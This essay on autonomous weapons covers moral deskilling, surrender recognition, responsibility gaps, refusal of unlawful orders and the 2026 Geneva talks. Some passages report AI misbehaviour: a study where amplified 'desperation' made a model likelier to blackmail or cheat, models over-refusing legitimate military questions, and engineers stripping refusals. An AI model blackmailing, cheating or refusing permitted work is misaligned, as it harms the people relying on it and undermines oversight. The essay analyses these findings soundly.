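Removing anger and fear would mainly help prevent crimes driven by strong feeling. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, point out that some of the worst killing in history was cold and orderly. In the Second Boer War, the British under Herbert Kitchener swept the country in organised drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. Nazi camp guards sorted prisoners by coloured triangles on their uniforms. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the *body count*, the number of enemy dead, which encouraged troops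 to kill people on slight evidence that they were enemies. Renic and Schwarz argue that similar processes can operate in milder forms, though they don't claim that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

Renic and Schwarz take three of these processes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. *Authorisation* lets people hand their moral judgement to someone above them. *Routinisation* breaks the killing into small technical tasks, so nobody has an obvious moment to object. *Dehumanisation* leads people to see the victims as things. They think autonomous weapons strengthen all three, because operators defer to a computer they can't fully understand, many people each do a small part of the work, and the software represents its target as a pattern in data.

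In *Enabling Soldiers with Robots*, Kneram (2012), a US Army colonel, quotes a related warning that robot armies could let small groups commit genocide "more quickly and with fewer human collaborators". A government that wants to kill a whole population has so far needed thousands of helpers, some of whom may warn the victims or desert.

Using robots may also gradually weaken soldiers' moral judgement through lack of practice. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) applies Kelman's ideas to this loss, called *moral deskilling*. A sergeant who has never had to decide whether to shoot may decide badly when the robot breaks down.

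The difficulty with the historical argument is that people carried out all these killings, and their feelings didn't stop them. These cases show that an organisation can overcome pity, but not that a machine would behave worse than the people it replaced. Heller adds that an autonomous weapon only carries out the targeting rules people have given it, so an army could give it lawful ones. The two sides continued the argument in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) and then *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025).

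Both sides are partly right because they are mostly discussing different crimes. The soldiers in the Iraq survey who kicked civilians were probably acting on impulse, which a robot wouldn't do. The pressure to raise the body count in Vietnam came from superiors, and a robot would act on it without feeling sick or ashamed. Unfeeling weapons would therefore improve the conduct of a disciplined army but make that of a murderous government much worse.

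Most armies fall between those extremes, and their standards can slip. Renic and Schwarz describe how the American drone programme began by killing confirmed senior terrorists, then moved on to people of less and less importance as the work became routine. Barack Obama later said that he had to remind those involved that "this isn't target practice". Standards could slip in the same way with software that permits attacks above a set level of certainty, if officials lowered that level a little each year.

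### Acting for moral reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object even to autonomous weapons that make no mistakes. They argue that a person who kills in war ought to do so for the right reasons, and that a machine can't act for moral reasons. One of their examples is a racist who joins the army of a country fighting a just war. He kills only lawful targets, but he does it because he hates their ethnic group. Most people would feel something is wrong with his conduct, although he breaks no rule of war.

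The example shows that motives matter to how we judge the soldier. It is less clear that they matter to the people he shoots at, who mainly want to live. Armies also accept soldiers who fight for the pay, and we don't usually think this wrongs the enemy. A defender of autonomous weapons can add that the commander who sends the machine may have good reasons, but he can't have reasons that apply to a particular man if he doesn't know the man is there.

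Artillery commanders are in the same position. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that critics have found it hard to explain why being killed by a machine should be so different from being killed by a person. They ask whether the usual concerns also apply to long-range weapons that people guide. If they do, the lack of a moral motive is probably one drawback to weigh against others. It might be a good reason to prefer a soldier to a machine that would cause equal harm, but it would be a poor reason if the machine killed half as many civilians.

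### Dignity

Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer, argues that the rights to life and dignity forbid fully autonomous weapons, even if they become clearly better than people at choosing targets and could save many lives. A person facing such a weapon, he argues, has not even a small chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity.

Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) separates two parts of the objection that killing by robots violates human dignity. The first is that somebody must answer for a killing. A government could meet this requirement by naming a responsible person in advance, although that might be unfair to that person. The second is that the killer must understand what it means to end a life, which a machine can't do even if a person is held responsible.

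The usual reply to the objection that robots don't understand what a human life is worth is that artillery shells and landmines don't either. Amanda Sharkey (2018) accepts that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, but points out that other weapons do too. She also finds the word "dignity" ambiguous and advises opponents of these weapons not to rely on it alone. Renic and Schwarz answer that the insult lies in how the target is chosen, since the wounds may be identical. Unlike a shell, which doesn't assess anybody, a robot would examine a particular man and class him as a thing to destroy, with no idea of what he is worth.

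That is a real difference, but it may not justify Heyns's conclusion. Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians in taking a village and autonomous weapons would kill five. A ban would protect everyone in the village from being killed by a machine, but five more people would die, and they too had dignity and a right to life. Sparrow, who earlier predicted that AI would direct human soldiers, supports a ban in *Robots and Respect*. He admits that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but thinks it is still strong enough to justify a ban.

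### A wounded man with one hand raised

An armed UGV drives into a ruined farmyard at dusk. A man in enemy uniform is sitting against a wall with a bleeding leg. He has raised his right hand, but his left is under his coat and a rifle lies within reach.

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and one who is unconscious or too badly hurt to defend himself. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. An attack is also forbidden if the attackers didn't recognise his condition but should have in the circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core of this rule.

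Software could probably identify the uniform, but that wouldn't settle whether the man is protected, because enemy soldiers can be too. He might be raising his hand to surrender or to shield his eyes from the vehicle's lights. His hidden hand could be holding a grenade or pressing on a second wound. If he reaches towards the rifle, he may want to push it away. If he passes out, his hand drops, but the law now protects him because he is unconscious, so a robot that spared only people with raised hands would shoot the most badly wounded.

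Arkin would say the robot is in a much better position than a soldier here. A frightened private coming through the gate has perhaps a second to decide, and he may have lost a friend that morning. The robot can stop, zoom in and play a recorded order to show both hands, because the army would lose only a vehicle if there were a grenade.

The critics would reply that the robot will wait only if somebody has decided that an enemy's life is worth risking a vehicle for. They would add that the private has been hurt himself and has seen men clutch their wounds, so he may understand at once what the hidden hand is doing. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor's rule is to stop treating him as a combatant and ask friendly forces to take him prisoner. But the robot must first recognise that the man is out of the fight, and Arkin lists this recognition among the unsolved problems.

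Some invented figures show how hard that is. Suppose the robot meets 1,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 20 are surrendering or helpless. Its software recognises 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will spare 19 of the 20, but it will also hold fire on 49 men who are still fighting. Only 28% of the soldiers it flags are really surrendering or helpless. A commander who loses vehicles because the robot held fire will want stricter criteria for flagging soldiers. If these reduce the false flags to 1% but recognise only 70% of real cases, the robot will hold fire on about 10 active fighters and shoot six men whom the law protects.

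Because robots are expendable, an army can risk using the gentler setting, which supports Arkin's argument. An enemy might then exploit that setting by pretending to surrender, even though faking a surrender in order to kill is a war crime.

Soldiers have surrendered to uncrewed machines in Ukraine. In late 2022 the Ukrainian military published a video telling Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut used gestures to plead with the crew of an attack drone. The Wall Street Journal reported that the crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to Ukrainian lines. One of the pilots reportedly said he had felt sorry for him. Russian soldiers are also said to have surrendered to robots and drones in the 2025 mission in the Kharkiv region that Zelensky praised.

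None of these accounts shows a weapon recognising a surrender by itself. At Bakhmut, a human pilot saw the man on a screen and took pity on him. Instructions like those in the video could make this easier for software, which would only have to detect an agreed signal, but they would be less useful to a man who couldn't stand up or see the drone.

### Do fear and mistrust do useful work?

Fear makes people notice things, so engineers may not be able to remove it and keep the soldier's judgement, although the phrase "without emotion" suggests they can. In *Conscience artificielle et monde militaire*, de Boisboissel (2019) considers whether armies could give machines an artificial conscience, by which he partly means the ability to judge whether an action is right. He agrees with Arkin that, if programmers can write the laws of war as algorithms, a machine could follow them better than a person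 because it wouldn't act out of stress, anger or revenge.

But he thinks soldiers recognise threats through mistrust, which he considers impossible to specify in a computer language. A smiling man may be hostile, an angry-looking man may be angry only with himself, and a child may point a toy gun. He also quotes the philosopher Dominique Lambert, who argues that moral judgement sometimes requires people to depart from the rules to preserve their spirit, and that no further rule can determine when. In the cemetery test, for example, a person could see that mourners in a field deserve the same respect as mourners in a cemetery.

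De Boisboissel's best example is a French-speaking cavalry officer's story from an African city in 2011. After an hour of fighting, his sector went quiet and his captain ordered him to advance. He felt uneasy and sent a scout vehicle to the crossroads about 50 metres ahead. The scout reported that it was clear, but the officer sent it to check again while the captain urged him to hurry. This time the scout found an enemy armoured vehicle waiting on the left. The officer said later that, objectively, his platoon could have gone forward the first time.

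Officers are more likely to remember a hunch that saved them than ten that came to nothing, so this is weak evidence for intuition in general. A rule to check each crossroads twice would also have found the vehicle, but a unit that followed it everywhere would hardly move. The officer's unease made him spend the extra time at one crossroads, shortly after a fight.

Software could reproduce some of fear's effects without the feeling by using a danger score that rises after contact with the enemy and falls slowly. The robot would check more carefully while the score is high. Pity could be harder to replace because it draws attention to details that nobody listed beforehand, such as how a man in a farmyard is holding his coat.

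Arkin, the leading advocate of unfeeling robots, has come to a similar view and wants to give them something that works like guilt. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) discusses moral emotions for machines, and his laboratory has demonstrated an autonomous robot with "guilt". In its simplest form, this could be a score that rises when an attack does more damage than expected and restricts the robot's weapons until someone has reviewed what happened. The robot wouldn't suffer, but it would become more cautious, which is the useful part of a soldier's guilt.

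Language models complicate the premise that robots lack feeling, because they can pick up emotional patterns that nobody deliberately gave them. In *Assessing and Alleviating State Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2025), Ben-Zion and colleagues had GPT-4 answer a standard anxiety questionnaire. Its score more than doubled after it read accounts of traumatic events, including military ones, and relaxation exercises lowered the score only partway to its original level. The higher score might reflect only a change of tone, since the model had just read a lot of prose expressing fear.

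Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports patterns of activity inside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm, but doesn't claim that the model felt anything. When researchers artificially strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely in tests to blackmail someone or cheat.

These findings would matter for a robot that used a language model to interpret orders, but they don't apply to the driving software in today's UGVs, which has a much narrower job. An army might buy a language-model robot because it can't panic, and then find that it takes desperate measures when its mission is failing. Engineers would have to test for that behaviour under pressure, even though the robot is a machine.

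### What evidence could settle

Much of Arkin's case can be tested. An army could stage several hundred encounters with actors who surrender, play wounded, fight on or fake a surrender, in smoke and rain as well as in daylight. Soldiers on the ground, operators at a screen and the software would all judge the same scenes. Researchers would count how often each would have shot a protected person and how often each would have spared an attacker. Soldiers on a training range aren't afraid of dying, so the test would overstate how well they perform in battle. A machine that did slightly worse than they did in the test might still do better in battle.

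Mercy is harder to count because a decision not to shoot usually leaves no record. Video from remotely operated weapons could provide one. Ukrainian units presumably have many recordings in which an operator watched an enemy soldier and let him go, and independent researchers could check how often the reason was pity rather than a flat battery or a better target. Until somebody does this work, the factual dispute will stay open. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a law article, explicitly takes no position on whether autonomous weapons can outperform people.

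No test result would settle the argument with Heyns, because he already assumes that the machines do better. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's objection would also still stand if the machines did well, though saving enough lives might outweigh it. Better sensors won't resolve these disagreements, which are about what people owe one another when they kill.

Writers agree more about what armies should do for now. Arkin wants autonomous weapons used only in narrow situations. In *War criminality* (2022), the campaign group Article 36 calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly rather than military vehicles. A weapon limited to vehicles would encounter fewer wounded men sitting against walls. It would still need a way to break off an attack, because the crew of a damaged vehicle may climb out with their hands up.

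## Who answers for what a robot does, and can it refuse an unlawful order?

If a soldier kills people who are trying to surrender, someone in the chain of command always has to answer for it. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues summarise it, gives every commander responsibility, authority and accountability. A colonel can delegate some authority to a captain, and the captain to a sergeant, but each must still explain to their own superior how the subordinate used it.

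The threat of punishment is useful mainly because it deters people from committing crimes. A sergeant who could go to prison has a reason to check a target again, even when nobody is watching. Guilt has a similar effect without a court, since a soldier who feels guilty may confess, or refuse to do the same thing next time. Neither the threat of punishment nor guilt works on a robot. Retraining it, as with the robot that blocked the gateway, leaves nobody to answer for the harm.

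If an army let commanders blame a machine for what it did, they would also have a reason to misuse it. They could send it on jobs no sergeant would risk a trial to do, and blame the software afterwards.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control it. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it.

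Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the machine. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes. The commander didn't choose the target, so blaming him would be unfair if the weapon really decides for itself. The machine can't be punished, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought that fighting a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

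The usual reply is that a human always chose to deploy the system. Wood argues that treating people as handlers makes their responsibility clear and traceable, and Assaad and Williams also assign responsibility to the people who decide to use the weapon. On this view, unpredictability is no excuse, because an officer who doesn't know what a weapon will do can choose not to use it, much as the owner of a dangerous dog can keep it on a lead.

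This is a good reply to an officer who took a foolish risk, but it is less helpful when the risk was sensible. Suppose tests show that a weapon wrongly attacks civilians once in 10,000 engagements, and that soldiers do so once in 1,000. An officer who picks the weapon has made a defensible choice, but the weapon will still eventually kill somebody wrongly. Careful soldiers also make honest mistakes for which nobody deserves blame, so deaths that are nobody's fault aren't unique to robots.

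The troubling cases are acts by robots that would be crimes if soldiers committed them. A soldier who clearly sees a man surrender and shoots him has committed murder. If a robot shoots a man after its cameras record his raised hands, the officer who deployed it may be guilty only of carelessness, and perhaps not even that. Somebody can nearly always be held responsible for something, as Wood says, but it may be a much smaller wrong than the killing.

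### One strike and the people behind it

Suppose a captain orders an armed UGV to attack military trucks on three kilometres of road between six and eight in the evening. A sergeant switches it on, then turns their attention to another vehicle. At ten past seven the software mistakes a baker's van for a military truck and fires, killing four civilians. The manufacturer had warned on page 61 of its test report that the software makes this mistake with about one civilian vehicle in 200 when the sun is low. Two weeks earlier, another unit's UGV had fired at a farm trailer.

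The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Its general rule requires intent and knowledge, which means the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The United States and Russia haven't joined the court, though their own laws also punish war crimes.

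*The operator.* The sergeant meant to attack trucks, so she probably lacks the intent. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Her position would be much worse if she had recognised the van on her screen in time to press stop, although a court would still have to decide whether failing to stop an attack amounts to directing it. A prosecutor would need a record of what the screen showed and evidence that she was looking at it. That evidence may not exist if she was supervising three vehicles.

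Her knowledge of the fault and the amount of traffic also matter. If 50 civilian vehicles used the road when the sun was low, a mistake rate of one in 200 gives a 22% chance of at least one wrongful attack. With 1,000 vehicles the chance is over 99%, and anyone who knew the mistake rate and the number of vehicles could hardly deny knowing what would happen. Taking a 22% risk is reckless, but most lawyers read the Rome Statute as requiring more than recklessness. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians when it tried Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo.

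*The commander.* A prosecutor could charge the captain with ordering the attack, but would face the same problem of intent. The prosecutor could instead rely on *command responsibility*, which makes a commander liable for crimes that he failed to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute, he must have had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes. He must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crimes or about to. He must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power.

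Under the narrower test of knowledge in the 1977 Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the commander must have had information that should have enabled him to draw the conclusion. If the report about the farm trailer reached the captain's inbox, it could count against him under either test. If it stayed at brigade headquarters, he probably wouldn't be responsible under the Protocol. The Hague court might still hold him responsible if a competent captain would have asked about earlier accidents before sending out such a weapon.

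Command responsibility is even harder to apply here because it covers crimes by subordinates, and a robot can't commit a crime without a guilty mind. If the sergeant made an honest mistake, she didn't commit one either, so there was no crime for the captain to prevent. Lawyers could try to extend the rule to machines, but no international court seems to have done so. If the captain sends the same UGV down the same road the evening after the van incident, however, he knows what it does, and a prosecutor can charge him over his own order.

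A case against a commander can fail even when the subordinates are human. In 2018 appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority held that the trial judges hadn't properly considered how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate troops in a foreign country. A captain might similarly argue that he couldn't investigate a robot's actions because his only evidence was a software log he couldn't read.

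A developer who helps someone commit a war crime is guilty of a crime under the Rome Statute only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. Engineers who wanted to build a good truck detector had no such purpose. They also warned the army about the fault, though page 61 was a poor place for the warning. If they had hidden the fault, national laws on fraud or negligence might apply. American manufacturers also have a strong defence against civil claims. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter, the Supreme Court protected contractors who build to specifications the government has approved and warn it of dangers they know about.

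*The state.* A state can be held responsible without proof of a guilty mind. Under the 1977 Protocol, a party to a war is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it may owe compensation if it breaks the rules. The families would still have to show a breach, such as a failure to take feasible precautions. Sending out a weapon at sunset despite page 61 looks like such a failure. But a state can't go to prison, it holds the logs, and international courts usually need its consent to hear a case.

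Everyone might therefore escape criminal punishment for the van, because the sergeant was mistaken, the captain hadn't heard about the trailer, and the engineers had disclosed the fault. The same can happen after an air strike by a human pilot, and any comparison with robots should take that into account. Robots may even help investigators, since a log is more reliable than the memories of frightened infantrymen, provided the army keeps it and hands it over.

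People may also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame for an automated system that he or she barely controlled. The sergeant is the obvious person to blame because her name is on the activation record. The officer who gave her three vehicles to watch, or who approved the weapon despite its test results, had more power to prevent the deaths.

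### What the duty to refuse guards against

Sometimes a weapon works as intended, but the order to use it is a crime. On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police enforced a new curfew in Arab villages near the Jordanian border, with orders to shoot anyone outside after five o'clock. Many villagers were still at work in the fields and hadn't heard about the curfew. At Kafr Qasim, the police killed nearly 50 of them as they came home. Units in several other villages had the same orders, but most of their officers let people through.

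The Israeli military court that tried the killers said that the unlawfulness of such an order flies over it like a black flag. Lawyers call such an order *manifestly unlawful*, meaning that an ordinary soldier should see at once that it is criminal, and soldiers must refuse it. Under the Rome Statute, obeying an order excuses a war crime only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey and didn't know the order was unlawful, and the order wasn't manifestly unlawful.

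The duty to refuse unlawful orders guards against a commander who has become a criminal. A chain of command is built to carry orders down quickly, and it carries criminal orders just as effectively as lawful ones. The duty gives each person below the commander a reason to stop such an order, and those who object can later testify to what happened. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between villagers and the soldiers who were killing them, and then reported what he had seen.

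Soldiers' refusal of unlawful orders is an unreliable safeguard. Most of the soldiers at My Lai didn't refuse, and the men convicted over the Kafr Qasim massacre were all free by early 1960. Soldiers also have to presume that ordinary orders are lawful, and can be punished for refusing a lawful one. But the safeguard is stronger when an order has to pass through many people. If each of ten soldiers has a 10% chance of refusing, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 65%. Ten robots running the same software would probably all obey or all refuse.

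When an army replaces soldiers with robots that have no conscience, the main thing it loses is the variation in how individuals respond to an order. The officers around Kafr Qasim reacted differently to the same order because they were different people. Robots in a fleet all respond the same way, so a criminal commander has only one safeguard to get past, and he may already have the password for it.

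### A machine that always obeys

The curfew order is a useful test of how a designer might deal with this. A machine that always obeys would carry it out, even for an enemy who had captured a controller. Kneram's quoted warning about robot armies and genocide applies most directly to this design.

The design has the advantage of leaving no responsibility gap for deliberate crimes. The officer who typed the order is a murderer in the same way as one who fires a rifle, and the log proves who gave the order. An obedient machine is also predictable, which the soldiers beside it need. Most armed UGVs in Ukraine work roughly like this, and they are tolerable because a soldier at the controls can still refuse an order.

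### A machine with fixed prohibitions

Arkin's ethical governor is the best-known design with built-in prohibitions. A governor that blocked attacks on anyone not identified as a combatant might have spared the farm workers, if it didn't mistake a hoe on someone's shoulder for a rifle. It would check the thousandth person by the same rules as the first, and an officer could not intimidate it into attacking.

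Somebody has to be able to change the rules, though, because the law has exceptions. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy fires from it and ignores a warning to stop. A robot that could never attack a hospital would give the enemy a safe firing position. But if its operator could lift the ban at will, the ban would not stop an operator who wanted to commit a crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants assurance that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters. That would stop the software from rewriting its own limits, but it would not stop humans from ordering a crime, as they did at Kafr Qasim.

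A better arrangement would let only an officer outside the commander's unit lift a prohibition, and would record who lifted it and why. Getting that officer's approval would take time, which matters if soldiers are under fire from the hospital. But the record would provide the evidence that was missing in the case of the van, because a commander who had asked for the prohibition to be lifted would find it hard to claim that he didn't know what the robot was about to do.

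### A machine that judges and refuses

The third design would assess each order and decline the unlawful ones. A language model could probably recognise the curfew order if someone typed it in plain words, because the order resembles famous crimes in the model's training data. But criminal orders can be less explicit. "Engage all movement on Route 5 after 17:00" might be lawful on a battlefield with no civilians but cause a massacre near a village. The commander could also split the work between machines, with one tracking people, another labelling them hostile and a third firing.

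The evidence on how AI models refuse in military use is new and fairly indirect. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), from the American company EdgeRunner AI, tested models on legitimate questions written by US Army and special forces veterans. Some models refused as many as 98% of them. This suggests that the models were reacting to subjects such as weapons and violence, and barely distinguished crimes from a soldier's ordinary work. The questions were requests for information, so the result doesn't show how a model would respond to an order to attack.

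The company also showed that an owner can easily remove this behaviour. Its engineers altered a military model, raising the share of questions it answered by about 66 percentage points with only a small loss on other military tasks. A general can intimidate or replace a soldier who has a conscience, but he can't quickly remove the conscience of every soldier. If an army can remove its machines' refusals, they offer little protection against that army's own leaders.

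If a robot can refuse orders, someone has to decide whose judgement it applies. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. Hegseth, who had ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use", moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about a contract, and no model refused an order, but it shows how a government is likely to react when someone outside the chain of command sets limits on its weapons. Both sides have a serious point, since voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's engineers, and the company knows better than its customer where its product fails.

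False refusals would probably determine whether armies let robots refuse orders. Suppose one order in 10,000 is manifestly unlawful, and the robot wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones. It would refuse about 100 lawful orders for every unlawful one it received. If some of those refusals left a platoon without covering fire, soldiers would demand a robot that obeyed. An enemy could also cause more refusals, for example by broadcasting the sounds of children from a bunker.

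Instead of refusing an order, a robot could hold its fire and send the order to a second named officer, who would have to approve it and answer for having done so. If 100 of every 10,000 orders needed confirmation, the burden on a planned attack would be light, but in an ambush even one confirmation may come too late. The robot should never be able to refuse an order to stop, because people may have no way to intervene if it wrongly keeps firing. Wrongly holding fire may also lead to deaths, but people can still take over the job.

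Fixed prohibitions with a query to a second officer seem the best of these choices for now, because people can inspect the rules beforehand and see afterwards who overrode them. They still don't replace the soldier who refuses, because the order goes through if the second officer is as criminal as the first.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on the elements of a possible agreement. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters in March 2026 that some states want new rules to bridge supposed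 accountability gaps, since the laws of war place obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December, states that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States would have to keep lethal autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of human command and investigate incidents that may involve violations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the sentence but added that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. The campaigners fear cases like that of the sergeant with three vehicles to watch, who could be held responsible without having that control.

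The draft called that control "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Hepworth and colleagues, the group had previously used "meaningful human control". Under the draft, those responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate its effects, partly by limiting its targets, area, operating time and number of attacks. People should be able to deactivate it in time. The weapon shouldn't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning while in use. This last restriction would remove much of what worried Matthias.

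These measures would have helped, but they would not have prevented the attack on the baker's van. The captain had already restricted the weapon to a particular road and particular hours. Requiring it to report back after one attack would have protected only the next van.

### The argument over "human"

At the last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair suggested changing the phrase to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one meeting, shows why the word order mattered. Israel supported the change because the old phrase might suggest continuous human control while a weapon operates. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls a weapon needs, as long as people use their judgement to apply the law. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" to cover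 both judgement and control.

Panama's delegate said the group had to keep a reference to human control in the text because human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible if a weapon's operation leads to a war crime. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, because incoming missiles may leave an air-defence crew only seconds, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

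The Red Cross took a middle position, that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in the particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This seems right, and it fits the law on other weapons, since nobody can steer an artillery shell after firing it. The inquiry would then focus more on the captain's choice of a busy road at sunset than on the sergeant's reaction time.

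In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the same session, the International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

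The group adopted its non-binding report by consensus after officially stopping the clock, so some accounts date the adoption to Friday 4 September and others to Saturday the 5th. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its understanding on the last day that references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

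According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report under negotiation lost its references to the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability in the final bargaining. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

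### The November conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November for a review conference. Russia's objections over procedure forced them to cancel several formal meetings, and the talks ran past four in the morning on 21 November. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

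The compromise requires the experts to move beyond discussion and, within two years, develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. But the UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026, and the conference didn't agree to negotiate one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

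The members could still put traceability back into the text by 2028. That might matter as much to the families of the people in the van as whether the instrument is binding. Existing law makes people and states responsible, but a prosecutor can't do much with that law unless someone can reconstruct what the weapon detected, who had set its limits, and what those people had read about its faults.
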